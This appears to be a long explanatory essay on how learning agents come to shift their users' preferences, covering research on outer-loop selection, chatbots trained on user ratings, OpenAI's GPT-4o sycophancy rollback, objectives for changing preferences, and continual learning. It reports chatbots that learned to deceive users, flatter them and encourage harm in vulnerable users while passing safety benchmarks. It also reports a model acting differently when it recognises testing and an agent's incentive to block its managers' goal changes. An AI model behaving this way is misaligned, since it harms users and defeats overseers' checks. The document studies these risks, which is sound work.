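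Ordinary learners with a discount factor of zero passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while they keep learning. They used population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each one still learned only from its immediate reward. A learner that had been cooperating was likely to have a higher reward when the outer loop compared them, and so to be copied.

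This happened even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice.

The same correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in those runs. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner tends to repeat its choices. Much of its data on cooperating therefore comes from steps after it cooperated, where cooperating earns 0, and much of its data on defecting comes from steps after it defected, where defecting earns −0.5. This can bring the two estimates close together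 or make cooperating look better.

A second test showed that prediction is vulnerable too. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Ordinary learners kept their predictions near zero, while population-based training often pushed the prediction upwards.

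Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so cooperating gives a learner little advantage when the outer loop selects among them. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary learners, with some exceptions. When the outer loop selected among ten learners after every step, they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

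Context swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and how often users came depended on how much the top article interested them, so some shift was guaranteed under any training method. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below.

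Companies often try several versions of a system on different users and keep the one with the best results, which is a kind of outer loop. If each version keeps the same users for weeks, the comparison may favour a version that has changed its users, even if every version was designed to optimise only for the next click. Moving users between versions would resemble context swapping, but the results of the news simulation give little reason to rely on it.

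### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

The incentives in these examples come from rewards that the researchers wrote down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. At the time, developers were becoming interested in supplementing paid annotators' ratings with free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

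The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that its developer had trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users rated its replies. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot held the next round of conversations. KTO suits such data because it needs only separate examples of good and bad replies, while the usual method compares two replies to the same message.

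The researchers wrote four kinds of task, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Task | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting the user's harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
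| Advice on a harmful action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. Each conversation had only one or two exchanges, so the behaviour emerged without a long horizon. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon would make the behaviour worse.

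Only some of this is influence as Carroll and colleagues define it. Someone who asks a political question already holds the view that the chatbot flatters, so the chatbot can earn a good rating without changing anything about the person. The advice task is a clearer case of influence, because the chatbot makes an undecided user more likely to act. In the booking task, the chatbot gives the user a false belief, which counts as influence if the cognitive state includes beliefs. In all four tasks, the chatbot could earn a good rating without serving the user well.

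### When only 2 percent of users are vulnerable

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would value an unwelcome truth, so they divided the users into two groups. Users in one group had background details suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. The other users were independent and rewarded good advice.

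Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It did not need to be told explicitly that a user was gullible, because it could use other details that differed between the groups.

Training can teach an agent to give harmful replies even if only a small minority of users rate them highly. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply gains 1 point with them and loses 1 point with anyone else. Giving that reply to everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96. Giving it only to vulnerable users would raise the average by 0.02, and the agent can learn to do this if the conversation contains clues about whether the user is vulnerable. An operator who watches the average rating would see a slight improvement.

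Standard safety tests did not detect the problem either. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), the chatbot trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. The benchmarks contained no conversations with the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

### How the remedies fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from two safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, the chatbot still behaved harmfully in therapy conversations. But its benchmark scores improved, so the added data could make a harmful model look safer.

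They then used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. This may be harder to detect, because users would eventually notice a missing ticket but might never become suspicious of advice against a trip.

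The judge often detected harmful replies in the therapy and political tasks, but it missed much of the subtler behaviour in the other two. Even where the judge detected the harm, the chatbot could become harmful by training on the borderline conversations that passed the filter.

The largest limitation of these experiments is their lack of real users. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the results show what training can do with such ratings but not how common such ratings are. The advice task is especially artificial because its users always had a good experience after the harmful action, and the researchers themselves call the setup unrealistic. They argue that the 2 percent result makes realism less important, because it requires only a few real users who reward harmful replies. This is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but the risk also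 depends on whether the chatbot can recognize those users, and real conversations may contain weaker clues than the simulated profiles.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study with real people by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead annotators about whether its answers to factual and coding questions are correct. Paid annotators are usually harder to target than users because the model has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

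### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI provided an example from a deployed system the following year. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

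OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

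Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

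The user trial had the same weakness as the training data. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. The expert testers' doubts were useful because they didn't depend on users' judgement, just as detecting inflated ride ratings required evidence independent of the ratings.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this would help more with flattery that users come to resent than with flattery they continue to enjoy, and that it could reward a chatbot for making users dependent on it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include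 thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The episode shows that rewarding a model partly for users' approval can favour replies that are bad for users, and that a trial based on approval may not reveal this. It is weaker evidence that the model influenced users' preferences, because the update was in full use for only a few days and OpenAI's accounts describe what the model said without measuring whether those preferences changed.

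### Telling influence from good service

Some services are meant to influence people. A teacher who leaves every student's interests and beliefs unchanged has achieved little, and people go to therapists in order to change. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes caused by good arguments or evidence. They therefore try to remove the agent's incentive to change people's preferences without giving it an incentive to preserve them, which might lead it to keep people from learning.

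Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired, and the trainer can either encourage her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she gives a reward of −100 for encouragement and 10 for being left alone. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and gives 100 for encouragement and −100 for being left alone. If the trainer then leaves her alone, she becomes tired again.

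The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat Bob and Diana alike. Many readers will think that the trainer should encourage Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, the difference must come from something missing from the model, such as whether the person was misled or would approve of the change after thinking it over. It is also not obvious that the trainer is right to override Diana's wish to rest.

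One reply is that the model is incomplete and that better measurement of what people value would separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the missing information matters but doubt that anyone could collect all of it in practice. Their own definition also lets people object to influence only indirectly, by giving the agent's actions a low reward. It does not separately represent people's preferences about how their preferences should change.

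Another problem is that the baseline of doing nothing has a clear meaning for a personal trainer but not for a news feed, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, showing ordinary news would count as influence.

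Where an inactive version does exist, a company can estimate the agent's influence by withholding the agent from a random group of users and comparing how the two groups' preferences change. This works best if the groups have little contact, because users whose preferences have changed may influence their friends. With many users like Bob and Diana, the results of both trials would include people who at first disliked what the agent did but later wanted more of it.

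## Whose judgement counts when preferences change

If an agent can change what a person wants, its designers must decide whether to score it by the person's earlier preferences, the later ones or some combination. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food, and they ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later preferences. The question is harder if the assistant has meanwhile soothed her worries about her health, because this makes her easier to satisfy.

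### Normative ambiguity

In the dynamic-reward model, each cognitive state θ has a reward function R_θ, which can also score steps the person lives through in another state. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected sum of R_θ over the run. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

Bob's case is ambiguous. Over ten steps, Bob in his natural state scores constant conspiracy theories at −1,000 and doing nothing at 100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores the conspiracy theories at 1,000 and doing nothing at −1,000. The agent's objective has to specify whose scores to add up, and the paper compares eight ways of choosing.

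### The current self and the final self

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's state at that step. The argument for it is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Bob's case is one counterexample, because the agent gains by turning him into someone who gives higher scores.

Carroll and colleagues also construct an unambiguous case, in which a person's original and changed selves both want the agent to do nothing. In their original state, the person gives a reward of 5 when the agent does nothing and 0 when it acts. Acting moves them into a state where they give 25 and 20 instead. Doing nothing for ten steps gives a total reward of 50, but acting nine times and doing nothing on the tenth step gives 185. Maximising real-time reward therefore leads to a policy that both selves reject.

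The person is better off in the second state, as a defender might claim, only if a 20 from one self means more than a 5 from the other. Nothing in the way an agent learns rewards guarantees that the two scores share a scale. If the selves knew how the agent would use their scores, each could also exaggerate without limit to outscore the other.

Myopic reward counts only the current self's score for the next step, so the agent gains no reward from changing later scores. But harmful influence can still raise reward within a single step, as in the clickbait example. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system leads it to the same policy as long-horizon planning, if its predictions are accurate enough.

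Final reward scores the whole run by the preferences the person has at the end. It suits cases where people learn to judge better, such as a music student who hated practising scales and is later glad of it. But it gives the agent even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because the person's earlier objections never count. Even a single step gives the agent a reason to influence Bob. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he will score that at 100, but if it does nothing, he will score that at 10. Chatbots are usually trained on human comparisons, which resembles this objective because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

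The same difficulty arises for governments that "nudge" people by changing how they present a choice. Under one proposed test, a nudge is acceptable if the person, fully informed and free of bias, would afterwards consider themselves better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) objects with the example of someone who prefers to remain childless but would love a child once they had adopted one. A nudge towards adoption would pass the test, but only because adopting would change the person's values.

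### The initial self and the would-be poet

Initial reward scores every step by the standards the person held at the start. This is attractive because an agent cannot raise its score by changing those standards later. It also resembles a common way of building AI systems, in which developers first learn a model of what people want and then train the agent to maximize the score that model gives.

Carroll and colleagues adapt their counterexample from *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit's 1984 book on personal identity and rationality. In their example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each step of it −10.

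Suppose the ambitious Derek gives 10 to each step he spends as a poet and 0 to any other step. The assistant encourages him for ten steps, and he is a poet from the second onwards. The run scores 90 by his initial judgement, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so on that basis the assistant should encourage him throughout. But the run scores −90 by his judgement at the time.

Derek's preferences changed because the assistant gave him what he had asked for, and the assistant gained nothing from the change. A fixed judge removes the agent's reward for influencing preferences, but the agent can still change them as a side effect, and it then ignores the unhappiness it has caused.

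Someone could defend the assistant by arguing that Derek's ambition was never about happiness. Parfit's present-aim theory, on which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones, would support encouraging him at first. But once Derek is a poet, his present aim is to stop. An assistant that replanned at every step from his current aims would then stop encouraging him, and would start again if his ambition returned.

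### Lock-in

Optimising initial reward can also keep people as they are. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term for the risk that advanced AI could lock in a society's values. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovers by chance, the best policy is to convert him again, because the agent still scores the run by his old judgement.

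Lock-in can also mean keeping someone away from new experiences. In a cooking game, a human player at first cares only about the team's score and delivering finished dishes. Carroll and colleagues assume that players come to enjoy whatever they do, so putting a single onion in a pot would make the player like that job as much as delivering dishes. A robot partner scored by the player's initial preferences may therefore block the player from the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score.

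Retraining the reward model at intervals won't help if Bob is a conspiracy theorist at each retraining, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories each time and the new reward model will match the old one.

Chance can break the cycle. Suppose Bob has a 5 percent chance of recovering on any day, and the agent converts him again the next day. A monthly questionnaire on a random day would find him in his natural state about 5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 44 percent. The retrained agent would then do nothing, and Bob would stay recovered. However, the same process could lock a sceptical Bob into being convinced if he happened to answer on a day when something he had read elsewhere had persuaded him. More frequent retraining makes both accidents more likely.

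### The self without the agent, and the ideal self

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the agent. This allows for ordinary growth instead of locking in the preferences of the first day. But Derek would have remained ambitious without the assistant, so an agent with this objective would also make him an unhappy poet. Nor does the objective reward helping people develop in ways they would not have managed alone.

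Constrained real-time reward is stricter. It allows only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without the agent, and picks the one with the highest real-time reward. This rules out influence by definition, including any tutoring that changes what a student knows or enjoys.

Privileged reward scores everything by the preferences of one chosen self. This works well if the designers know which self to trust, such as Bob before he encountered any conspiracy theories. Some philosophers would choose an idealized self that is fully informed, calm and impartial, but nobody can ask such a self what it wants, so the designers have to guess. Even if they choose the right self, the person may not remain that self. For example, privileging the ambitious Derek's preferences again turns him into the unhappy Derek.

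### Only what every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, gives every self a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged in state θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without making another worse off.

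The example that best supports this objective is Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor ranks staying stuck last. The agent may therefore encourage either career.

For Bob and for Diana, the tired user of the AI personal trainer, ParetoUD permits the agent only to do nothing. It also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the agent could teach Bob to check his sources, and Bob would welcome it. ParetoUD still forbids the lesson if the conspiracy theorist he could become would hate it, even though that self would exist only if the agent created him.

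A second example from Pettigrew suggests the condition can also be too permissive. Someone without children values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value these lives at 12 and 8 respectively. They prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards it would satisfy every self. Pettigrew nevertheless considers the nudge wrong, because it is better to live a life one values at 120, with a slight regret, than a life one values at 12.

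His objection relies on comparing scores between selves, which ParetoUD is designed to avoid. Carroll and colleagues also think that when all of a person's selves agree, the agent should respect their judgement. Whether ParetoUD can permit harm therefore depends on whether a person's scores at different times are comparable.

### Is every objective harmful or too cautious?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing bad influence or are too cautious to be practical. The table shows the best policy under each objective for runs of at least three steps that start with Bob in his natural state, Derek ambitious and Diana tired. Where policies tie, the table lists the least desirable one, as the paper does.

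| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage until the last step | Encourage |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
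| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

No general rule in the table both leaves Bob alone and encourages Diana, because the two cases are mathematically identical. Privileged reward can do both only if someone chooses a different kind of self for each case. With a good choice, this objective is neither harmful nor too cautious, so the main difficulty is that the formula does not specify which self to choose.

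The evidence for excessive caution is weaker than the evidence for harm. Carroll and colleagues label each recommendation as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and stress that readers may disagree. By their own labels, constrained real-time reward behaves well or nearly well in all five of their worked examples. The argument that caution is excessive therefore depends mainly on services outside those examples, such as teaching and therapy. For a news feed, an objective that rules out most influence may be reasonable. If no action passes ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

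The paper tests eight objectives but does not prove that all others fail. It also looks for an optimal policy, which may be too demanding a standard. As the paper points out, people often help friends whose preferences are changing, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which self to serve.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Philosophers have studied such choices from the viewpoint of the person who will change. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes both what someone knows and what they care about. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) gives parenthood as an example, because people can learn what being a parent is like for them only by becoming one, and many then prefer to have had the very child they have. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argues that there is no rational basis for choosing to change oneself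 in this way.

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, disagrees. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and values each possible life by a weighted average of how those selves would value it. In his first adoption example, the person values parenthood at 8 before adopting and 128 afterwards, and values a childless life at 12. With a weight of ¾ on the present self and ¼ on the future one, parenthood scores

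¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38,

which is more than 12. In the second example, parenthood scores 99 and a childless life 120. Pettigrew therefore accepts a nudge only if these averages favour it both before and after the change.

This gives the answer he wanted in the second example, but it approves the nudge in the first, which he had initially called illegitimate. Any weight above about 3 percent on the future parent favours adoption. The method also needs scores that can be compared between selves, so it has the same weakness as real-time reward.

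Over Bob's ten steps, the average comes out in favour of conspiracy theories if his converted self, the conspiracy theorist, has more than 55 percent of the weight. That self has 90 percent if every step counts equally, but 25 percent with the weights from the adoption examples. Diana's numbers are the same, so encouraging her while leaving Bob alone requires giving her energetic self more weight than his converted self gets.

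Pettigrew's theory allows such differences. He thinks people should normally give each of their selves some weight, but may ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may also owe more weight to a self who made sacrifices for them. The weights can include moral information that the dynamic-reward model leaves out, but someone has to supply that information.

Pettigrew acknowledges that many people have never settled how much weight to give their future selves. An agent that talks to someone every day could also affect how they settle it. Carroll and colleagues warn that if people revise their weights at each decision, their plans may become inconsistent. They add that people's present preferences may already include concern for their future selves, which the average would then count twice.

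### Doing nothing, teaching and therapy

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the two general rules that leave both Bob and Derek alone, need a definition of doing nothing, as does natural-shifts reward. For a social media feed, researchers have used several baselines: posts in order of time, random posts, another recommender, or no platform at all. A policy passes ParetoUD if every self likes it at least as much as the baseline, so a company could pass by comparing its feed with random posts, which nobody wants. Requiring the policy to pass against several plausible baselines would make this harder, but would also lead to still more caution.

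Teaching and therapy raise a different objection to rules against influence. A patient who seeks treatment for a phobia wants to become someone who no longer avoids the thing they fear. This is a preference about future preferences, as is Alice's request to refuse her later orders. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, so that the agent could distinguish changes the person asked for from those they didn't. This would help with the patient but would not settle Alice's case, because the later Alice wants to cancel the earlier one's request.

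### When designers revise the goal

Designers also change what they want from an agent, but they can do so openly. When New York City revised its formula for drivers' pay, the old and new rules were both in writing, and the commission that issued them had the power to replace the old one. A company running a dispatch program only had to know who had the authority to change the rule, without deciding whether the earlier or the later commission had better judgement.

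Whoever has authority over a matter often gets to decide which goal applies, even if the new goal is worse. Alice's authority over her own diet is a reason to let her cancel her instruction, but she used that same authority to give up her right to cancel, which is a reason to refuse. An assistant could avoid part of the problem by asking her at the start what conditions should apply if she changes her mind, such as a day's delay.

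An agent may still have a reason to interfere with an authorized revision. Suppose managers plan to cut a matching system's target for waiting times from ten minutes to five. An agent scored throughout by the old target may lose reward if it must work towards the new one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent scored by whichever target is in force also has a reason to prevent it, because ten minutes is easier to achieve, and it would gain further by persuading the managers to accept fifteen. These are the same incentives that initial and real-time reward created in Bob's case.

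Authority over a goal also has limits. A company may decide that its recommender should maximize viewing time, but this gives it no authority over what Bob believes. People with authority can also rely on evidence the agent has shaped. OpenAI was entitled to release its GPT-4o update, but it gave great weight to user approval that the model may have won through flattery. Designers who revise a goal because of an agent's results therefore need some evidence the agent could not have influenced, such as the judgement of people who have not used it.

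## Whether a deployed agent should keep learning

If engineers freeze an agent's policy at deployment, the agent cannot learn new ways to influence its users, but it also cannot update its policy when the market changes. Supporters of continual learning argue that most deployed agents lose more by not learning than they would risk by learning. They start by defining the problems in which an agent should never stop learning.

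### When an agent counts as having stopped

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. The paper treats an agent as a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The designer chooses a basis, a set of such functions that count as fixed policies. For a neural network, the natural basis has one function for each possible setting of its weights. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience.

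An agent has stopped learning if, after some history h, it behaves like a single member λ_B of the basis from then on:

λ(hh′) = λ_B(hh′) for every h′ that can follow h.

A continual learner never settles permanently on one behavior. A network whose learning rate shrinks to zero is not a continual learner, because it settles on one setting of its weights. A problem is continual if every agent with the highest achievable performance on it is a continual learner.

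Whether an agent should keep learning depends on the basis. In the earlier example, two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, which swap every hundred steps. If the basis contains only "always choose the first action" and "always choose the second", the best agent has to keep switching between them, so the problem is continual. If the designer adds the policy "change action every hundred steps", the best agent can adopt it at the start and keep it, so the problem is no longer continual, even though the environment is the same.

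The paper proves that, outside a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. It argues that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which policies a designer can build. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the need for continual learning depends on both the agent and its environment, so a larger network or a longer memory may remove it.

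In the paper's experiment, a grid world had ten versions with different walls and rewards, and at each step it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching version. Averaged over 250 runs, a learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 earned more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero. The researchers call this conclusion unsurprising.

### The argument from a world too big to learn

Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to deployed agents. They rely on two premises:

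1. The world is more complex than the agent can represent, or than it can learn with its time, data and computing power. Javed and Sutton named this the Big World Hypothesis in 2024.
2. After deployment, the agent still receives a reward that it can trust.

One argument for continued learning is that no fixed policy available to the agent stays best, so the best agents keep using the reward to improve. This argument does not apply to checkers, for example, because a program solved the game in 2007 and has nothing left to learn.

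The conclusion needs one more assumption, because continual learning helps only when recent experience helps predict what comes next. Suppose an agent can store only a single forecast of tomorrow's demand, which is 0 or 10 depending on a calendar of events too complicated for it to learn. If the busy days are scattered so irregularly that one day's demand doesn't help predict the next, always forecasting 5 has an average squared error of 25, while repeating yesterday's demand has an error of 50. The fixed forecast is better even though the world exceeds the agent's capacity. If busy and quiet days come in month-long runs, repeating yesterday's demand is wrong only about once a month, and its error falls to about 3.3. Recent experience is probably predictive in most markets, but engineers can check this in their own data.

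### The rusting pendulum

To illustrate the argument, Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a joint that rusts. The agent observes the position and speed of a hinged rod and applies one of seven torques to try to hold it upright. Its reward is always negative, but is closer to zero the more upright and steady the rod is. Friction slows the rod in proportion to its speed, and the friction coefficient grows roughly with the square of time.

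One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, with no resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner on a pendulum without rust but fell behind on a rusting one, because a policy learned at low friction did not push hard enough once the joint had stiffened. The pattern held across 30 runs. The paper plots the rewards but does not give final scores.

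The copies amount to a policy that engineers replace about eight times during the run, so the experiment shows that this interval was too long for this rate of rusting, but it did not test shorter ones. The copies also had no memory and chose each torque from the rod's current position and speed alone, so they could not detect that the same torque now moved the rod less. A frozen policy that compared its recent torques with their effects might have pushed harder without any change to its weights. The joint rusts at the same rate however the agent moves the rod, so the experiment covers only external drift.

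### The case for freezing the policy

Freezing a policy lets engineers test exactly what they will deploy. They can run it on thousands of recorded cases, list its failures and restrict its use accordingly. Next month the agent will still be running the policy they tested, whereas an agent that keeps learning will replace that policy at its next update.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy is not a viable safer option, because as the world changes, either the policy performs worse or people have to intervene, and both carry risks. They add that safety rules change too, and that a continual learner might adapt to new rules without retraining from scratch. They are right that test results go out of date. But when a frozen policy starts to perform worse, engineers know that the policy has not changed, which narrows the search for the cause. With a learner, the cause could be the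 latest update, a change in the world or both.

A stronger reply is that tests may not predict how even a frozen policy behaves once deployed. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on a coding model at the software company Cursor, says the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and then behaves differently.

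Another defence of train-then-fix is that periodic retraining is also adaptation. Behdin and colleagues agree that a system that retrains forever can satisfy the definition. They object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, which limits the agent to what people know. They consider this limit most serious in places people have not explored, such as other planets, and in tasks with no upper limit on performance, such as stock trading. In a ride market, engineers know much more about what to expect, and requiring their approval provides a safeguard, although it also causes delay. Retraining from a fresh network also avoids the loss of plasticity that can affect networks after long training.

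The reward lost to the delay depends on the kind of drift. Suppose the loss from using an outdated policy grows with the square of its age and reaches 9 percent of the reward after 30 days. Quadratic growth is natural for slow drift, because reward changes little near the best policy.

| Time between retrainings | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 percent |
| 7 days | 0.16 percent |
| 1 day | 0.003 percent |

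Retraining weekly instead of monthly recovers almost all of the loss, and learning continuously could add at most another 0.16 percentage points. But a policy retrained weekly could entirely miss a sudden change such as the New Year's surge in Miami, which lasted only a few days.

A broadly trained policy may also adapt without retraining. For example, a language model can often use a new programming library as soon as it has read the documentation, with no change to its weights. Behdin and colleagues regard such abilities as a good start, but limited by what the model encountered in training. They accept that this could count as continual learning if the text in the model's context counts as part of its changing internal state. They consider it an open question whether a limited amount of text can support exploration and help the model work out which of its actions led to a reward.

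The remaining objection is that the reward may be rare, delayed or wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner can get detailed feedback in an instrumented factory but only occasional feedback in a home, and a worn sensor could give it misleading data. Behdin and colleagues answer that an agent can sometimes learn from partial feedback by predicting the rewards it does not observe, though they acknowledge that the theory does not yet apply to their setting. They do not claim that an agent should keep learning where no trustworthy reward exists.

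This restriction is fair, but it makes the case for continual learning depend on which rewards engineers can trust. Behdin and colleagues name click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance rates as reliable signals that companies neglect. But clicks can reward an agent for influencing its users, as earlier examples showed, and coding assistants have found ways to exploit feedback even without influencing users.

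### The best agent and the safer agent

In a continual problem, by definition, the best possible learner does better than any fixed policy in the basis. But an operator's particular learner may do worse than a fixed policy. For example, the robot that tracked each day's returns kept running and earned less over 100 days than a robot with a policy frozen at walking.

"Best" in the definition also means best by the chosen measure of reward. The chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users in harmful plans was improving by that measure. If it had kept learning, it would have become less safe as long as the ratings stayed the same.

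Average performance can also hide rare failures. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that testing misses. With monthly updates, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1.2 percent. With an update every five hours, or 1,752 a year, it is 83 percent. To bring the yearly risk back to 1.2 percent, the chance per update would have to fall to about 7 in a million. Small updates are probably less risky than large ones, and a company that updates often can also repair faults quickly, so the real difference may be much smaller. Even so, an operator who switches from monthly to five-hourly updates needs evidence that each new update is far less likely to introduce a serious fault than a monthly one.

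Freezing an agent can be more dangerous than letting it keep learning when its environment changes in ways that affect safety. Behdin and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that repeats one task and slowly loses accuracy as its joints wear. The operator then has to weigh the harm from growing inaccuracy against that from a bad update, and the definition does not help with that comparison. Behdin and colleagues also advise engineers to monitor the learner continuously and have a fallback policy in case it behaves unexpectedly, so they do not treat learning as safe in itself.

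### How Cursor Tab learns when to stay silent

Cursor Tab, the tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, is one of the main examples that Behdin and colleagues offer of successful continual learning. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how it works. Each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can suggest an edit or show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

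0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance brings an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 20 percent chance brings −0.05. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making suggestions only when the chance is above 25 percent. The older approach is to train a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, the rival product GitHub Copilot scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid those that scored below 15 percent.

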